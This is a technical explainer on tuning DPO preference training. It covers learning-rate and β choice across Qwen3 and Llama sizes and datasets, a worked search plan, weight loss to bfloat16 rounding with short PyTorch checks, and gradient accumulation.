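Validation loss is some help in choosing settings. In preliminary searches, Mahadik and colleagues used an automatic method to minimise it over 20 runs for each model size. On the static benchmarks, the chosen settings had a mean regret of only 0.16 and ranked first for the 4B and 14B models. On the chat benchmarks, the mean regret was 0.39, and the settings chosen for the 1.7B model ranked 16th out of 18. The chosen learning rates were high, at 4.7e-5 for the 1.7B model and 2.6e-5 for the 4B. These runs started from SFT checkpoints trained differently, so their regrets are not directly comparable with those from the main grid. Still, the results suggest that minimising validation loss leads to learning rates that are much too high for good conversation.

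### Chat and static benchmarks point to different rates

The best settings Mahadik and colleagues observed on the Dolci data depend heavily on the benchmarks. An asterisk marks a learning rate at the edge of the range tested for that model, so the true optimum may lie outside that range.

| Model | Best for chat | Best for static | Best for all eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 8e-6*, β 0.01 | 4e-6, β 0.04 | 4e-6, β 0.01 |
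| Qwen3-1.7B | 4e-6, β 0.02 | 8e-6*, β 0.01 | 8e-6*, β 0.01 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4e-7*, β 0.01 | 2e-6, β 0.01 | 2e-6, β 0.01 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4e-7*, β 0.01 | 4e-6*, β 0.01 | 1e-6, β 0.01 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4e-7, β 0.01 | 4e-6*, β 0.02 | 4e-7, β 0.01 |

The best learning rate for static benchmarks is five times the best rate for chat with the 4B model, and ten times with the 8B and 14B models. The 8B Llama model shows the same pattern on a smaller grid, with 1e-6 best for chat and 4e-6 best for static benchmarks. Choosing a rate by all eleven benchmarks together favours the static ones, because seven of the eleven are static. Giving the two groups equal weight lowers the best rate from 2e-6 to 1e-6 at 4B, and from 1e-6 to 4e-7 at 8B.

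Nearly every β in the table is 0.01, the lowest value tested, so the best β could be lower. For the 4B model, the researchers ran the two lowest learning rates only with β = 0.01, so the 4B chat result does not show whether a larger β would work better at such a low rate. The best settings are most certain for the 14B chat model, because the researchers also tried learning rates of 1e-7 and 8e-8 and found nothing better.

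The four chat benchmarks also ranked the settings more consistently than the static benchmarks did. The mean rank correlation between pairs of chat benchmarks ranged from 0.47 to 0.84 across the five sizes, while for static benchmarks it ranged from −0.10 to 0.27. The chat benchmarks could agree and still be wrong, since judge models can share biases. Disagreement among the static benchmarks doesn't make them invalid, because a setting that helps with mathematics may well harm truthfulness. A static average can therefore hide losses on individual abilities, so it is better to read those scores one by one.

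Relying on a single chat benchmark can also be misleading. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rankings of the nine settings on AlpacaEval 2 had weak negative correlations (−0.17 to −0.42) with those on the other three benchmarks, which correlated with one another at 0.87 to 0.95. Mahadik and colleagues suggest that this may be because AlpacaEval's judge outputs only one token and gives no reasoning, but they did not test this.

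The choice of judge mattered little for most models. From 1.7B upwards, the combined chat rankings from the two judges correlated at 0.90 to 0.98. At 0.6B the correlation was −0.27, possibly because the responses were too similar in quality for the judges to separate. This makes a very small model a poor stand-in for tuning a larger one for chat.

### Transfer between models

If the best settings changed smoothly with model size, developers could tune a small model and calculate the settings for a large one. Mahadik and colleagues fitted a smooth surface to the chat scores at each Qwen3 size and took the learning rate at its peak. This estimated best learning rate rises from 0.6B to 1.7B, then falls steadily from 1.7B to 14B. A plausible reason for the fall is that each output in a wider layer adds up the effects of more weights, so the same change to every weight has a larger total effect.

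The fitted rise in the best chat rate from 0.6B to 1.7B is less certain, because the best rate in the actual runs was higher at 0.6B than at 1.7B, and the two judges disagreed at 0.6B. The downward trend from 1.7B is clearer, but it comes from one model family. The best chat rate for Llama also falls with size, from 4e-6 at 1B to 2e-6 at 3B and 1e-6 at 8B. However, the highest and lowest of these rates are at the edges of the grid, and the 8B model belongs to a different release from the other two.

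Even if the best learning rate follows a trend, a particular setting may not transfer between models. Rankings of the nine shared settings by chat performance had a correlation of 0.70 between the 0.6B and 1.7B models, and of 0.48 to 0.82 among the 4B, 8B and 14B models. Every correlation between a small and a larger model was negative, from −0.13 to −0.72, so settings that were good for the small models tended to be bad for the larger ones.

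A learning rate of 4e-6 with β = 0.01 was the best shared setting for both small models on all eleven benchmarks. Its regret was 0.997 on the 4B model, nearly the worst of any available setting, but only 0.29 on the 8B model, which is further from the small models in size. The 4B model's best shared setting had a regret of 0.22 at 8B and 0.78 at 14B. Some of this irregularity may be noise, because each setting was run only once, but a developer planning a single expensive run would face the same uncertainty.

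Models of similar size from different families did not reliably produce similar rankings either. The correlation between rankings was 0.67 for Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B, but −0.40 for the two 8B models.

### Transfer between datasets

Mahadik and colleagues also replaced the Dolci preference pairs with 60,000 from UltraFeedback, keeping the models and SFT checkpoints fixed. For every model of 1.7B or more, the best shared setting on UltraFeedback was a learning rate of 4e-6 with β = 0.04, the highest values of both in the shared grid. The table gives the regret from using one dataset's best shared setting on the other, measured on all eleven benchmarks.

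| Model | Best on Dolci | Best on UltraFeedback | Regret, Dolci to UltraFeedback | Regret, UltraFeedback to Dolci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 4e-6, β 0.01 | 4e-6, β 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4e-6, β 0.01 | 4e-6, β 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2e-6, β 0.01 | 4e-6, β 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1e-6, β 0.01 | 4e-6, β 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1e-6, β 0.01 | 4e-6, β 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

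For the two largest models, the best setting on either dataset was the worst on the other.

Besides the content of their pairs, the runs differed in the number of updates (about 469 on UltraFeedback and about 2,031 on Dolci) and in the length at which the researchers cut off responses. For the 8B model, the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates was 0.0020 in the best Dolci run (1e-6 × 2,031) and 0.0019 in the best UltraFeedback run (4e-6 × 469). Perhaps the model needed about the same total movement on both datasets, so the shorter run needed a higher rate.

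Results from partway through the Dolci runs suggest that run length does not fully explain the difference. After only 600 updates, the ranking of settings for the 8B model already had a correlation of 0.76 with the final ranking. If a short run were enough to favour high rates, the two rankings should have been quite different. The data probably matters too, but two datasets are too few to show which of its properties are responsible. Either way, a change in the dataset or the number of updates is a good reason to search again.

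### What short runs can tell

Settings transfer badly, so the best evidence comes from testing them on the target model and data. These tests don't all have to be full runs. Mahadik and colleagues saved checkpoints at roughly every tenth of a run and compared the ranking at each checkpoint with the final ranking. The table gives the correlations at about 30% of training. The Dolci values are for all eleven benchmarks, and the UltraFeedback values are for chat.

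| Model | Dolci, 600 updates | UltraFeedback, 144 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.63 | 0.65 |

For the 4B model on Dolci, the setting that led at 600 updates was also the best at the end. In the Llama runs, the settings that led at 400 updates, about 20% of a run, also finished best for the 3B and 8B models. For the 1B model, the setting that led at that point had a regret of 0.145.

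The early rankings are good enough to rule out weak settings, but they don't always identify the best one. They are less reliable for the larger models, which are the most expensive to train, and they can fluctuate. On UltraFeedback, the correlation between the 1.7B model's early and final chat rankings was only 0.08 at update 96, but recovered to 0.72 by update 144.

All of these checkpoints come from runs scheduled for the full length. At 30% of training, the learning rate was still close to its peak. In a separate run planned to finish at that point, it would already have decayed to zero. The study provides no evidence on how well such shorter runs predict a longer one.

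### What adaptive search adds

An adaptive search uses the results of earlier runs to decide what to try next. Mahadik and colleagues compared four adaptive methods with random search in simulation. They fitted the logged results in four ways to estimate the score for any learning rate and β within the tested range, and then let each method search with two runs at a time.

With enough time for eight full runs in succession, or about 16 in total, only conformalised quantile regression (CQR) clearly beat random search under all four fits. CQR predicts a range of likely scores for each untried setting. Its combined chat score was 0.08 to 0.16 standard deviations higher than random search, which reached 0.95 to 1.22. Methods that stop weak runs early had larger gains at 14B, of 0.24 and 0.29 under one of the fits. At 1.7B, no method had a clear advantage.

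When the budget covered only about two full runs, no adaptive method did better than random search, because time ran out before the methods had results to learn from. CQR, for example, begins with five random trials. A fixed grid is therefore a reasonable choice for a search of ten runs or fewer. The simulated budgets left out evaluation time, which made up about 29% of the computing time in the study.

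### Smaller sweeps with milder results

Some other experiments found much less sensitivity to these settings. Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to decide whether two questions have the same meaning, using the correct label as the chosen response and the wrong label as the rejected one. At a learning rate of 5e-6, β values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 gave accuracies of 89.72%, 89.75% and 89.69%. Raising the learning rate to 2e-5 with β = 0.2 gave 89.61%.

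Across the β values tested, the results differ by at most about 24 of the 40,430 development examples. The same learning rate and β later reached 90.05% in another of the paper's experiments, a bigger change than any within the sweeps. The sweep results are essentially flat because the response is a single label, so small changes cannot add up over a long sequence, and the model cannot ramble or drift into a strange style. The loss printed in the paper also has no reference model, and if that loss was the one used, β would not control the distance from one.

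Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, used a larger model and longer text. They trained Ministral-8B using DPO with LoRA to judge whether an answer keeps to the documents provided. They counted a prediction as correct if the model gave the better response a higher log-probability than the worse one. The table shows their sweeps of the learning rate and β, each with the other setting at its default.

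| Learning rate (β = 0.1) | Accuracy | β (learning rate 2e-5) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5e-6 | 70.5% | 0.01 | 70.1% |
| 2e-5 | 73.7% | 0.05 | 71.8% |
| 5e-5 | 72.1% | 0.1 | 73.7% |
| 1e-4 | 69.4% | 0.2 | 72.9% |

The untrained model scored 56.8%, so even the worst setting achieved about three-quarters of the largest gain. Franzone and colleagues call the learning rate sensitive and saw spikes in the gradient norm at 5e-5. But the best and worst settings differ by 4.3 points, which is only 16 of the 373 test pairs. They also used the test pairs to choose the settings, with one run for each, which makes the best score look slightly better than it is. A later model with the same settings scored between 71.6% and 72.7% across three seeds. The difference between the best and worst settings is therefore probably real, but the order of those in the middle is uncertain.

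Both experiments measure how well a model ranks a given right answer above a given wrong one, which is close to what DPO trains, but neither tests what the model writes after DPO. The large losses in the Qwen3 grid and Mistral-7B's sharp response to β both appeared when models had to produce whole answers. Flat results from a sweep on a classification task are therefore weak evidence that the same settings are safe for a chat model.

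### Methods that adapt β automatically

The training program can also adjust the settings for each pair or prompt. RMiPO, a method proposed by Liao and colleagues, keeps β fixed and adjusts a target margin instead. It uses the policy to estimate how much more closely the chosen response depends on the prompt than the rejected one does, and sets a larger margin when the difference is small. Liao and colleagues report better results than existing methods on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, with 15 to 20% fewer training resources. Part of that saving is plausible because the method has no reference model.

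They justify leaving β alone by arguing that it only rescales the gradient and does not change where training settles. This is wrong when labels conflict. If annotators split three to one over a pair, the DPO loss is lowest at βh = log 3 ≈ 1.1, so the policy would settle at h ≈ 110 with β = 0.01 and at h ≈ 11 with β = 0.1. RMiPO also needs values for β and for the smallest and largest target margins, so it still requires tuning.

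Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, come closer to adapting β itself. They divide each prompt's margin by a learned number between 0.5 and 2, which is equivalent to using a β between half and twice the usual value. The number is meant to be higher where preferences are less certain. Their strongest version also uses length normalisation and annotators' ratings of preference strength. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this version's responses beat those of ordinary DPO in 68.0% of comparisons on one set of 400 prompts and 65.3% on another of 800, with a reward model as the judge. On AlpacaEval, its win rate was 21.6%, against 16.4% for DPO.

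These gains come from three changes at once, so they do not show how much the adaptive scale contributes. The method also needs much more computing time. To learn the scale, Khorasani and colleagues first train five auxiliary policies, each on four-fifths of the prompts, which is about as much training as four full runs. That is enough time for 13 ordinary DPO runs stopped at 30%. For most projects, the evidence better supports using that time for a direct search.

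### A worked search plan

For an 8B chat model with full training, the summed loss and about 260,000 pairs, a full run has roughly 2,030 updates at 128 pairs per update.

1. Fix the SFT checkpoint, the dataset, the batch size and the number of epochs. Decide in advance which benchmarks will determine the choice, and how large a drop on any static benchmark is acceptable.

2. Start with nine settings: learning rates of 3e-7, 1e-6 and 3e-6, each with β at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. This covers most of the range in which the larger Qwen3 models did best, and includes the common default of β = 0.1. For a model below 2B, raise the rates to 1e-6, 3e-6 and 1e-5. For LoRA, multiply the rates by ten to thirty. For the length-normalised loss, multiply β by the typical response length, which gives about 3, 9 and 30 for responses of 300 tokens.

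3. Schedule every run for the full 2,030 updates, but pause it at 600. Save the weights and the optimiser's state so that the best runs can continue later, and keep a checkpoint from update 400.

4. Score both checkpoints from each run, and the SFT checkpoint, on at least three chat benchmarks. Convert the scores to standard deviations and average them. Read the static benchmarks separately, and look at some of the responses. If the top three settings at 400 and 600 updates have fewer than two in common, continue all the runs to 800 and score them again.

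5. Widen the grid if the best setting is at an edge. If it is 3e-7 with β = 0.01, for example, try 1e-7 with β = 0.01 and 3e-7 with β = 0.003. Continue until the settings on both sides of the best one score lower, or until the differences become too small to matter.

6. Finish the best three runs and choose between the final models. Nine runs at 30% and three more at the remaining 70% amount to 4.8 full runs. The 8B runs on Dolci by Mahadik and colleagues took an average of about 105 H100 hours each, so this would take about 505 hours, compared with 945 for nine full runs. Each setting added in step 5 costs another 32 hours, and evaluation is extra.

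7. Train the best two settings again with a different random seed and, if possible, score them with a second judge. If the two seeds differ by as much as the two settings do, choose the lower learning rate, because it is likely to leave more of the SFT model's abilities intact.

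## Can steps this small be lost to rounding?

A step of 5e-7 is too small to change most of a language model's weights if the training program stores them in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that GPUs commonly use. The program rounds each step away without an error message. Storing the weights in float32, a 32-bit format, prevents this, but some common set-ups don't use it.

### A weight of 0.02 in bfloat16

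Both formats work like scientific notation in base two, with a sign, an exponent and a fixed number of significant digits. They cover nearly the same range of sizes, but bfloat16 keeps 8 significant bits and float32 keeps 24. Between one power of two and the next, bfloat16 has only 128 evenly spaced values. For a weight between 2^e and 2^(e+1) in size,

spacing = 2^(e−7)

A weight near 0.02 lies between 2^−6 (about 0.016) and 2^−5 (about 0.031), where stored values are 2^−13, or about 1.2e-4, apart. The program rounds to the nearest value, so an update must exceed half that spacing, about 6.1e-5, to change the weight. An early AdamW step is roughly the size of the learning rate, so at a learning rate of 5e-7 the step is about 120 times too small. The stored weight stays the same, so the next step is lost in the same way.

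Only weights smaller than 2^−12, or about 2.4e-4, would move at all, because half the spacing falls below 5e-7 only in that range. A weight just under the limit would move by a full spacing of 9.5e-7, almost twice the intended step.

Singh (2026) states in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* that rounding always removes an update smaller than 1/512 of the weight, and for some weights it removes updates of up to 1/256. Singh's experiments on vision-language-action (VLA) models, which control robots, show that applying this rule to the learning rate underestimates the loss, because many AdamW steps are much smaller than the learning rate. At a learning rate of 1e-4, steps of that size would leave 12% of the weights in one model unchanged, but the runs lost 79 to 99% of their updates.

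### What master weights do

Near 0.02, float32 values are about 1.9e-9 apart, so float32 records a step of 5e-7 to within 0.2%. Mixed-precision training therefore keeps a float32 copy of the weights, called the master weights, for the optimiser to update. It uses a copy rounded to bfloat16 for the large matrix multiplications, where speed matters most.

Small steps can then add up in the master copy. If the weight near 0.02 starts exactly on a bfloat16 value and always moves in the same direction, 123 steps of 5e-7 take the master copy past the halfway point to the next bfloat16 value, and the working value changes by 1.2e-4. With bfloat16 weights alone, the weight would still be at its starting value after ten thousand steps.

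| What the program stores | Mixed precision | bfloat16 only |
|---|---|---|
| Weights the optimiser updates | float32 | bfloat16 |
| Weights in matrix multiplications | bfloat16 copy of the above | The same bfloat16 weights |
| Gradients | float32 or bfloat16 | bfloat16 |
| AdamW's two running averages | float32 | bfloat16 |
| Memory per parameter | About 16 bytes | About 8 bytes |

Training an eight-billion-parameter model in bfloat16 alone takes about 64 GB of memory instead of 128 GB, before counting the intermediate results of the forward pass. That saving is the main reason to train this way.

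Rounding can also affect AdamW's running averages. At the usual setting, the average of squared gradients can fall by at most 0.1% per step, which is less than half a bfloat16 spacing. An average stored in bfloat16 can therefore rise after a large gradient but never fall again, which makes later steps smaller. Rounding the weights is still a problem on its own. When *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* kept the gradients and optimiser state in float32 but the weights in bfloat16, the best learning rate still followed the pattern of a bfloat16 run.

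### How much DPO loses

Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, measured the effect in DPO itself by training Qwen2.5-0.5B on UltraFeedback for 600 steps of eight pairs, with and without float32 master weights. The table gives the share of weights that finished exactly where they started and compares how far the weights moved overall in the two versions.

| Learning rate | Unchanged, bfloat16 only | Unchanged, master weights | Distance moved with master weights, relative to bfloat16 only |
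|---|---|---|---|
| 5e-7 | 99% | 0% | 14 times as far |
| 5e-6 | 91% | 0% | 5 times as far |
| 5e-5 | 37% | 0% | 1.8 times as far |

The surviving updates also had less effect for their size. Shiromani estimated how strongly each set of weight changes altered the model's next-token probabilities. Combined with the distances, these estimates imply that without master weights, the KL divergence from the starting model was roughly 2,000 times smaller at a learning rate of 5e-7 and about 30 times smaller at 5e-6. A developer could easily mistake the 5e-7 run without master weights for one with too low a learning rate.

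Raising the rate compensates to some extent. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* swept the rate for DPO on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with β = 0.1 and eight pairs per update. By final training loss, the best rate for the full set of layers was about 1.7e-7 with master weights and 5.4e-6 without them, or 32 times as high. In bfloat16 alone, the share of weights that move grows roughly in proportion to the learning rate. Halving the rate then halves both the step size and the number of weights that move, so each update makes about a quarter of the progress. A rate tuned without master weights is therefore likely to be much too high with them.

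Models with float32 and bfloat16 weights can perform equally well if each has a suitable learning rate. In the same study, SFT of a 6.7-billion-parameter coding model gave 64.0% on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, with either format, though the learning rate was eight times higher for bfloat16. At equal learning rates, the difference can be very large. At 2.5e-6, one of Singh's robot models succeeded in 80.9% of attempts with float32 weights and 5.1% with most weights stored in bfloat16. The gap was hard to see in the training losses, which were 0.19 and 0.25. Both versions were undertrained at that learning rate. At the default, which is ten times higher, they succeeded in 97.7% and 89.0% of attempts.

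There seems to be no published DPO experiment that trains with and without master weights, tunes the learning rate for each, and compares the quality of the models' answers. The DPO evidence covers weights and training loss, and the evidence on task performance comes from other kinds of training.

### Why released models have so many unchanged weights

Many weights in released DPO models are identical to those in the SFT checkpoint. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) found that 76% were unchanged in the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 DPO model and 88% in the 70-billion-parameter one, which might suggest that preference training only needs to adjust a small part of the network. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) found that SFT typically left 0.6 to 18.8% of weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning (RL) left 36 to 92% unchanged.

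But rounding explains most of the unchanged weights. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99% of gradients in their RL runs were non-zero. The optimiser therefore computed an update for nearly every weight, but rounding the weights to bfloat16 erased about 99% of those updates.

Shiromani has the most direct evidence on rounding in DPO. Two re-runs of the published DPO recipe for a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model kept float32 master weights throughout. When the finished models were rounded to bfloat16, 47.8% and 47.9% of their weights matched the SFT checkpoint, compared with 47.9% in the released model. The recipe had therefore moved many weights by amounts too small to show up in bfloat16.

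The training method still matters because it determines how far the weights move. In the released seven- and eight-billion-parameter models that Shiromani measured, DPO changed the weights by 0.04 to 0.14% of their overall size, while SFT changed them by about 15%. At a peak learning rate of 5e-7, even a weight near 0.02 that moved in the same direction in all 480 updates of a run would end only about one bfloat16 spacing from where it started.

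Rounding a finished model once is much safer than rounding it after every step. In the OLMo 2 re-runs, rounding once at the end changed Shiromani's measure of the update's effect on the outputs by only 3%. A large share of unchanged weights in a saved bfloat16 file therefore doesn't prove that the run lacked master weights.

### The working copy can lag behind

Master weights keep small steps from disappearing, but the model still computes with the rounded copy, which lags behind them. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, measured this delay during RL at a learning rate of 1e-6. Only 0.4 to 0.5% of the rounded weights changed at each step, and the rounded model was 50 to 150 steps behind the master weights. In one test, a single step raised a model's accuracy on 64 logic puzzles from 17% to 84% when the model ran in float32, while the rounded version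 stayed at 19% over three steps.

*Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026) found that about eight times as many weights changed early in training when they were rounded to float16 rather than bfloat16. Both are 16-bit formats, but float16 has three more bits of precision and a narrower range. The bfloat16 runs learned more slowly at first but usually caught up.

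DPO doesn't sample responses during training, but it also computes its margins and gradients from the rounded weights. A delay of 50 to 150 steps would be a substantial part of a 480-update run. It is unknown whether DPO has a delay that long, or whether the delay does any harm.

### Stochastic rounding and compensated summation

If there is not enough memory for master weights, the program can use stochastic rounding, which rounds each value up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result correct on average. For the weight near 0.02, a step of 5e-7 is about 0.4% of the spacing, so the weight has a 0.4% chance of moving by the full 1.2e-4. Over 480 steps in one direction, it should move by two spacings on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. This is very noisy for one weight, but the errors are independent and partly cancel across a large matrix.

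Kahan (compensated) summation instead saves what rounding removed in a second bfloat16 number and adds it to the next update. Bfloat16 values are closer together near zero, so this second number can store steps too small to change the weight. *Revisiting BFloat16 Training* (2020) reports that with Adam, this method uses 33% less memory for weights and optimiser state than full float32 training, and 43% less than mixed precision with a separate working copy.

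Compensation can fail at the lowest DPO learning rates. A weight near 0.02 moves only once the saved remainder reaches 6.1e-5. With steps of 8e-8, the learning rate of the seven-billion-parameter *Olmo 3* Think model, a remainder stored in bfloat16 would stop growing at about 3.1e-5, where the gap between adjacent bfloat16 values is too wide for a step that small to change it, so the weight would not move.

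Results for stochastic rounding are mostly encouraging. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) found no statistically significant difference between float32 weights and stochastically rounded bfloat16 weights when fine-tuning with Adafactor, a relative of Adam that uses less memory, and the results were close in pretraining. *Stochastic Rounding for LLM Training* (2025) reports that its own version of the method beat mixed precision, but cites earlier experiments in which stochastic rounding did worse than mixed precision, by 7% in validation perplexity for one model and 2% in validation loss for another. In Gao and Gao's RL runs, stochastic rounding or a similar correction for the working copy beat ordinary rounding by an average of 6.1 points across 25 matched pairs of runs. This only worked when the program also calculated the loss with the same rounded copy that had generated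 the responses. None of these experiments tested DPO.

### Precision of the log-probabilities

Rounding can also affect the loss. Between 256 and 512 in magnitude, bfloat16 values are 2 apart, so a sequence log-probability near −300 can be off by up to 1. The margin h combines four such numbers, so its error can reach 4. With β = 0.1, βh can be off by 0.4, and a pair whose true margin is zero could have a gradient weight anywhere from 0.40 to 0.60.

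Rounding may erase small improvements. If the policy raises a chosen response's log-probability from −300 to −299.2, bfloat16 still stores it as −300. Length normalisation doesn't solve the problem, because bfloat16 has the same number of significant digits at every scale. An average just below −1 per token can be wrong by about 0.004, or more than 1 over 300 tokens.

Three parts of the calculation should therefore use float32.

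- **The log-softmax**, which turns the model's raw scores for each possible token (logits) into log-probabilities. It subtracts the logarithm of a sum over the whole vocabulary from the token's own score. Suppose the score is 20 and the logarithm is 20.01, which makes the token's probability 0.99. In bfloat16, both numbers become 20 and the probability becomes 1.
- **The sum over tokens.** Once a running total in bfloat16 reaches −256, adding a token with a log-probability of −0.9 leaves it unchanged. Responses of 400 and 600 such tokens would both end up at −256. Many GPU libraries avoid this by using float32 for the running total, but they may still round the result to bfloat16.
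- **Stored values**, including any reference log-probabilities saved for later. Each response needs only one number, so float32 costs two extra bytes.

Converting the logits to float32 is the only part that takes much memory. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, a 1,000-token response needs about half a gigabyte, although a program can process the response in pieces. The conversion can't restore digits that the output layer has rounded off. The policy and the reference model make identical rounding errors while their weights are identical, so a starting loss of 0.693 doesn't show that the precision is adequate.

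### Which set-ups are safe, and how to check

According to Hugging Face's manual, the DPO trainer in TRL loads a model in float32 by default when the user gives its name, and does the heavy arithmetic in bfloat16, so the float32 weights serve as master weights. Loading the model with `dtype=torch.bfloat16`, which the manual also shows, removes them. Users who load the model themselves and pass it to the trainer may also lose them, because the loading function now takes the format from the model's configuration, which is often bfloat16. The trainer's `bf16=True` setting doesn't help in either case because, as Shiromani explains, the optimiser still updates the bfloat16 weights directly.

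Singh examined 12 open robotics codebases and found that 9 had a default or documented recipe that trained bfloat16 weights with no float32 copy. One program had a float32 option that didn't apply to most of the weights, which Singh discovered only by running it. Five of the nine used LoRA, where the risk is smaller because the learning rates are higher and one of the two added matrices starts at zero. The frozen original weights can safely stay in bfloat16 because training doesn't update them.

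The surest check is to look at the weights in a running job. First, print their formats just before training starts:

```python
print({p.dtype for p in model.parameters() if p.requires_grad})
```

If the only result is `torch.float32`, the weights can accumulate small steps. If `torch.bfloat16` appears, small steps may be lost to rounding unless the optimiser keeps its own float32 copy of the weights. PyTorch's AdamW does not keep one, but some distributed training libraries do.

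For full training with PyTorch's AdamW, a second test counts how many entries of one attention matrix stay the same after an update:

```python
w = next(p for n, p in model.named_parameters()
         if p.requires_grad and "q_proj.weight" in n)
before = w.detach().clone()
# run one optimiser step here, after warm-up
print((w == before).float().mean().item())
```

This check is best run after warm-up, when the learning rate is no longer close to zero. The fraction of unchanged weights should be near 0 with float32 weights; Singh found at most 0.2% unchanged per step in one model. With bfloat16 weights at normal DPO learning rates, it will be close to 1. An attention matrix is a better choice for the check than the token embeddings, because the embedding rows for tokens missing from the batch may not change in any format.

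If the test shows that updates are disappearing, the next step is to reload the model in float32 and search for the learning rate again, starting well below the old value.

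## What does batch size change, and is gradient accumulation the same as a larger batch?

A larger batch makes each update less noisy but means fewer updates per pass through the data. Gradient accumulation makes a large batch possible when only a few pairs fit in GPU memory. With the standard DPO loss, it produces the same gradient as processing all the pairs at once.

### From one pair per GPU to 128 per update

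The global batch size is a product of three settings:

global batch size = pairs per GPU × number of GPUs × accumulation steps

The eight-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model was trained on eight GPUs with 128 pairs per update. If each GPU has room for only one pair at a time, each update takes 16 accumulation steps, because 1 × 8 × 16 = 128. In each step, every GPU does a forward and backward pass on one pair and adds the gradient to a running total. After the sixteenth step, the GPUs combine their totals and the optimiser updates the weights once.

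Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, gives an example with a target batch size of 64 pairs. With two pairs per GPU, a single GPU needs 32 accumulation steps and eight GPUs need four. For models above seven billion parameters, Roitman puts the limit at one or two pairs per GPU, assuming 80 GB of memory and texts of 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, so two pairs amount to four sequences of that length.

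Keeping the global batch at 128 on different hardware means changing the number of accumulation steps. With two GPUs instead of eight, for example, the program needs 64 steps instead of 16.

### Why the gradients match

The loss for a batch of B pairs is the mean of the losses for the individual pairs, so its gradient is the mean of their gradients:

∇L = (1/B) Σ gᵢ

Accumulation splits the B pairs into K micro-batches of m pairs each, so B = Km. The program finds the mean gradient of each micro-batch and then averages the K results:

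(1/K) Σₖ [(1/m) Σ gᵢ] = (1/Km) Σ gᵢ = (1/B) Σ gᵢ

This works because each pair's loss depends only on that pair and the current weights, and the weights don't change until every micro-batch is done.

This example uses four pairs with β = 0.1 and a single weight in the model. For each pair, d is the rate at which raising this weight increases the log-probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The pair's gradient is then −β · σ(−βh) · d.

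| Pair | h | Loss | σ(−βh) | d | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 4 | −0.200 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.371 | 0.31 | 2 | −0.062 |
| 3 | −8 | 1.171 | 0.69 | −1 | 0.069 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 10 | −0.018 |

The mean of the four gradients is −0.211 / 4 ≈ −0.053. With two micro-batches of two pairs, the means are −0.131 and 0.0255, which also average to about −0.053. The loss is 0.563 either way.

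Two separate updates on two pairs each would give a different result. The first update would use −0.131 alone and would change the margins of pairs 3 and 4 before the program computed their gradients.

The program also has to divide by K, the number of accumulation steps, because just adding up the micro-batch means makes the gradient K times too large. AdamW cancels most of a constant factor like this, so the run can look normal, although gradient clipping will trigger more often than intended. With 16 accumulation steps, a summed loss starts at about 11.1 instead of 0.693, so the mistake may be visible in the first logged loss.

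### When accumulation is not exact

The calculation above assumes micro-batches of equal size. A dataset of 60,000 pairs gives 468 full batches of 128, with 96 pairs left over. On eight GPUs with one pair each, those 96 pairs take 12 accumulation steps instead of the usual 16. If the program still divides by 16, the last gradient is a quarter too small. In a different setup, where the leftover micro-batches hold 2, 2 and 1 pairs, averaging their means gives the lone pair a weight of one-third instead of one-fifth. Either error affects only one update per epoch, and some programs avoid both by dropping the leftover pairs.

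A more serious error arises when the loss is an average over tokens. In October 2024, the developers of Unsloth, an open-source fine-tuning library, showed that supervised fine-tuning with accumulation gave different results from the equivalent large batch. Hugging Face's Transformers library had the same problem. The training code averaged the loss over the tokens in each micro-batch, then averaged the results across micro-batches, even though they contained different numbers of tokens.

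Suppose one micro-batch has 100 response tokens with a mean loss of 2.0, and another has 900 with a mean loss of 1.0. Processed together, they have a mean loss of (200 + 900) / 1,000 = 1.1. Accumulation averaged the two means instead, giving (2.0 + 1.0) / 2 = 1.5, so each token in the short micro-batch counted nine times as much as one in the long micro-batch. The fix was to count the tokens in all the micro-batches first, then divide the sum of the token losses by that total.

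The standard DPO loss avoids this error because it sums the token log-probabilities within each response and then averages over pairs. The length-normalised loss also avoids it, since each response's token count affects only its own pair. But some DPO recipes add an SFT term on the chosen responses, and the error can return if the program averages that term over tokens.

Dropout is another exception in programs that leave it on. Because dropout is random, the accumulated gradient equals the large-batch gradient only on average.

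Some related methods use a statistic of the whole batch inside the loss. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) trains on single responses marked good or bad, and compares each one with a baseline estimated from mismatched prompts and responses in the same batch. With gradient accumulation, KTO computes a separate baseline for each micro-batch, and these baselines are noisier than the single one it would compute from a large batch.

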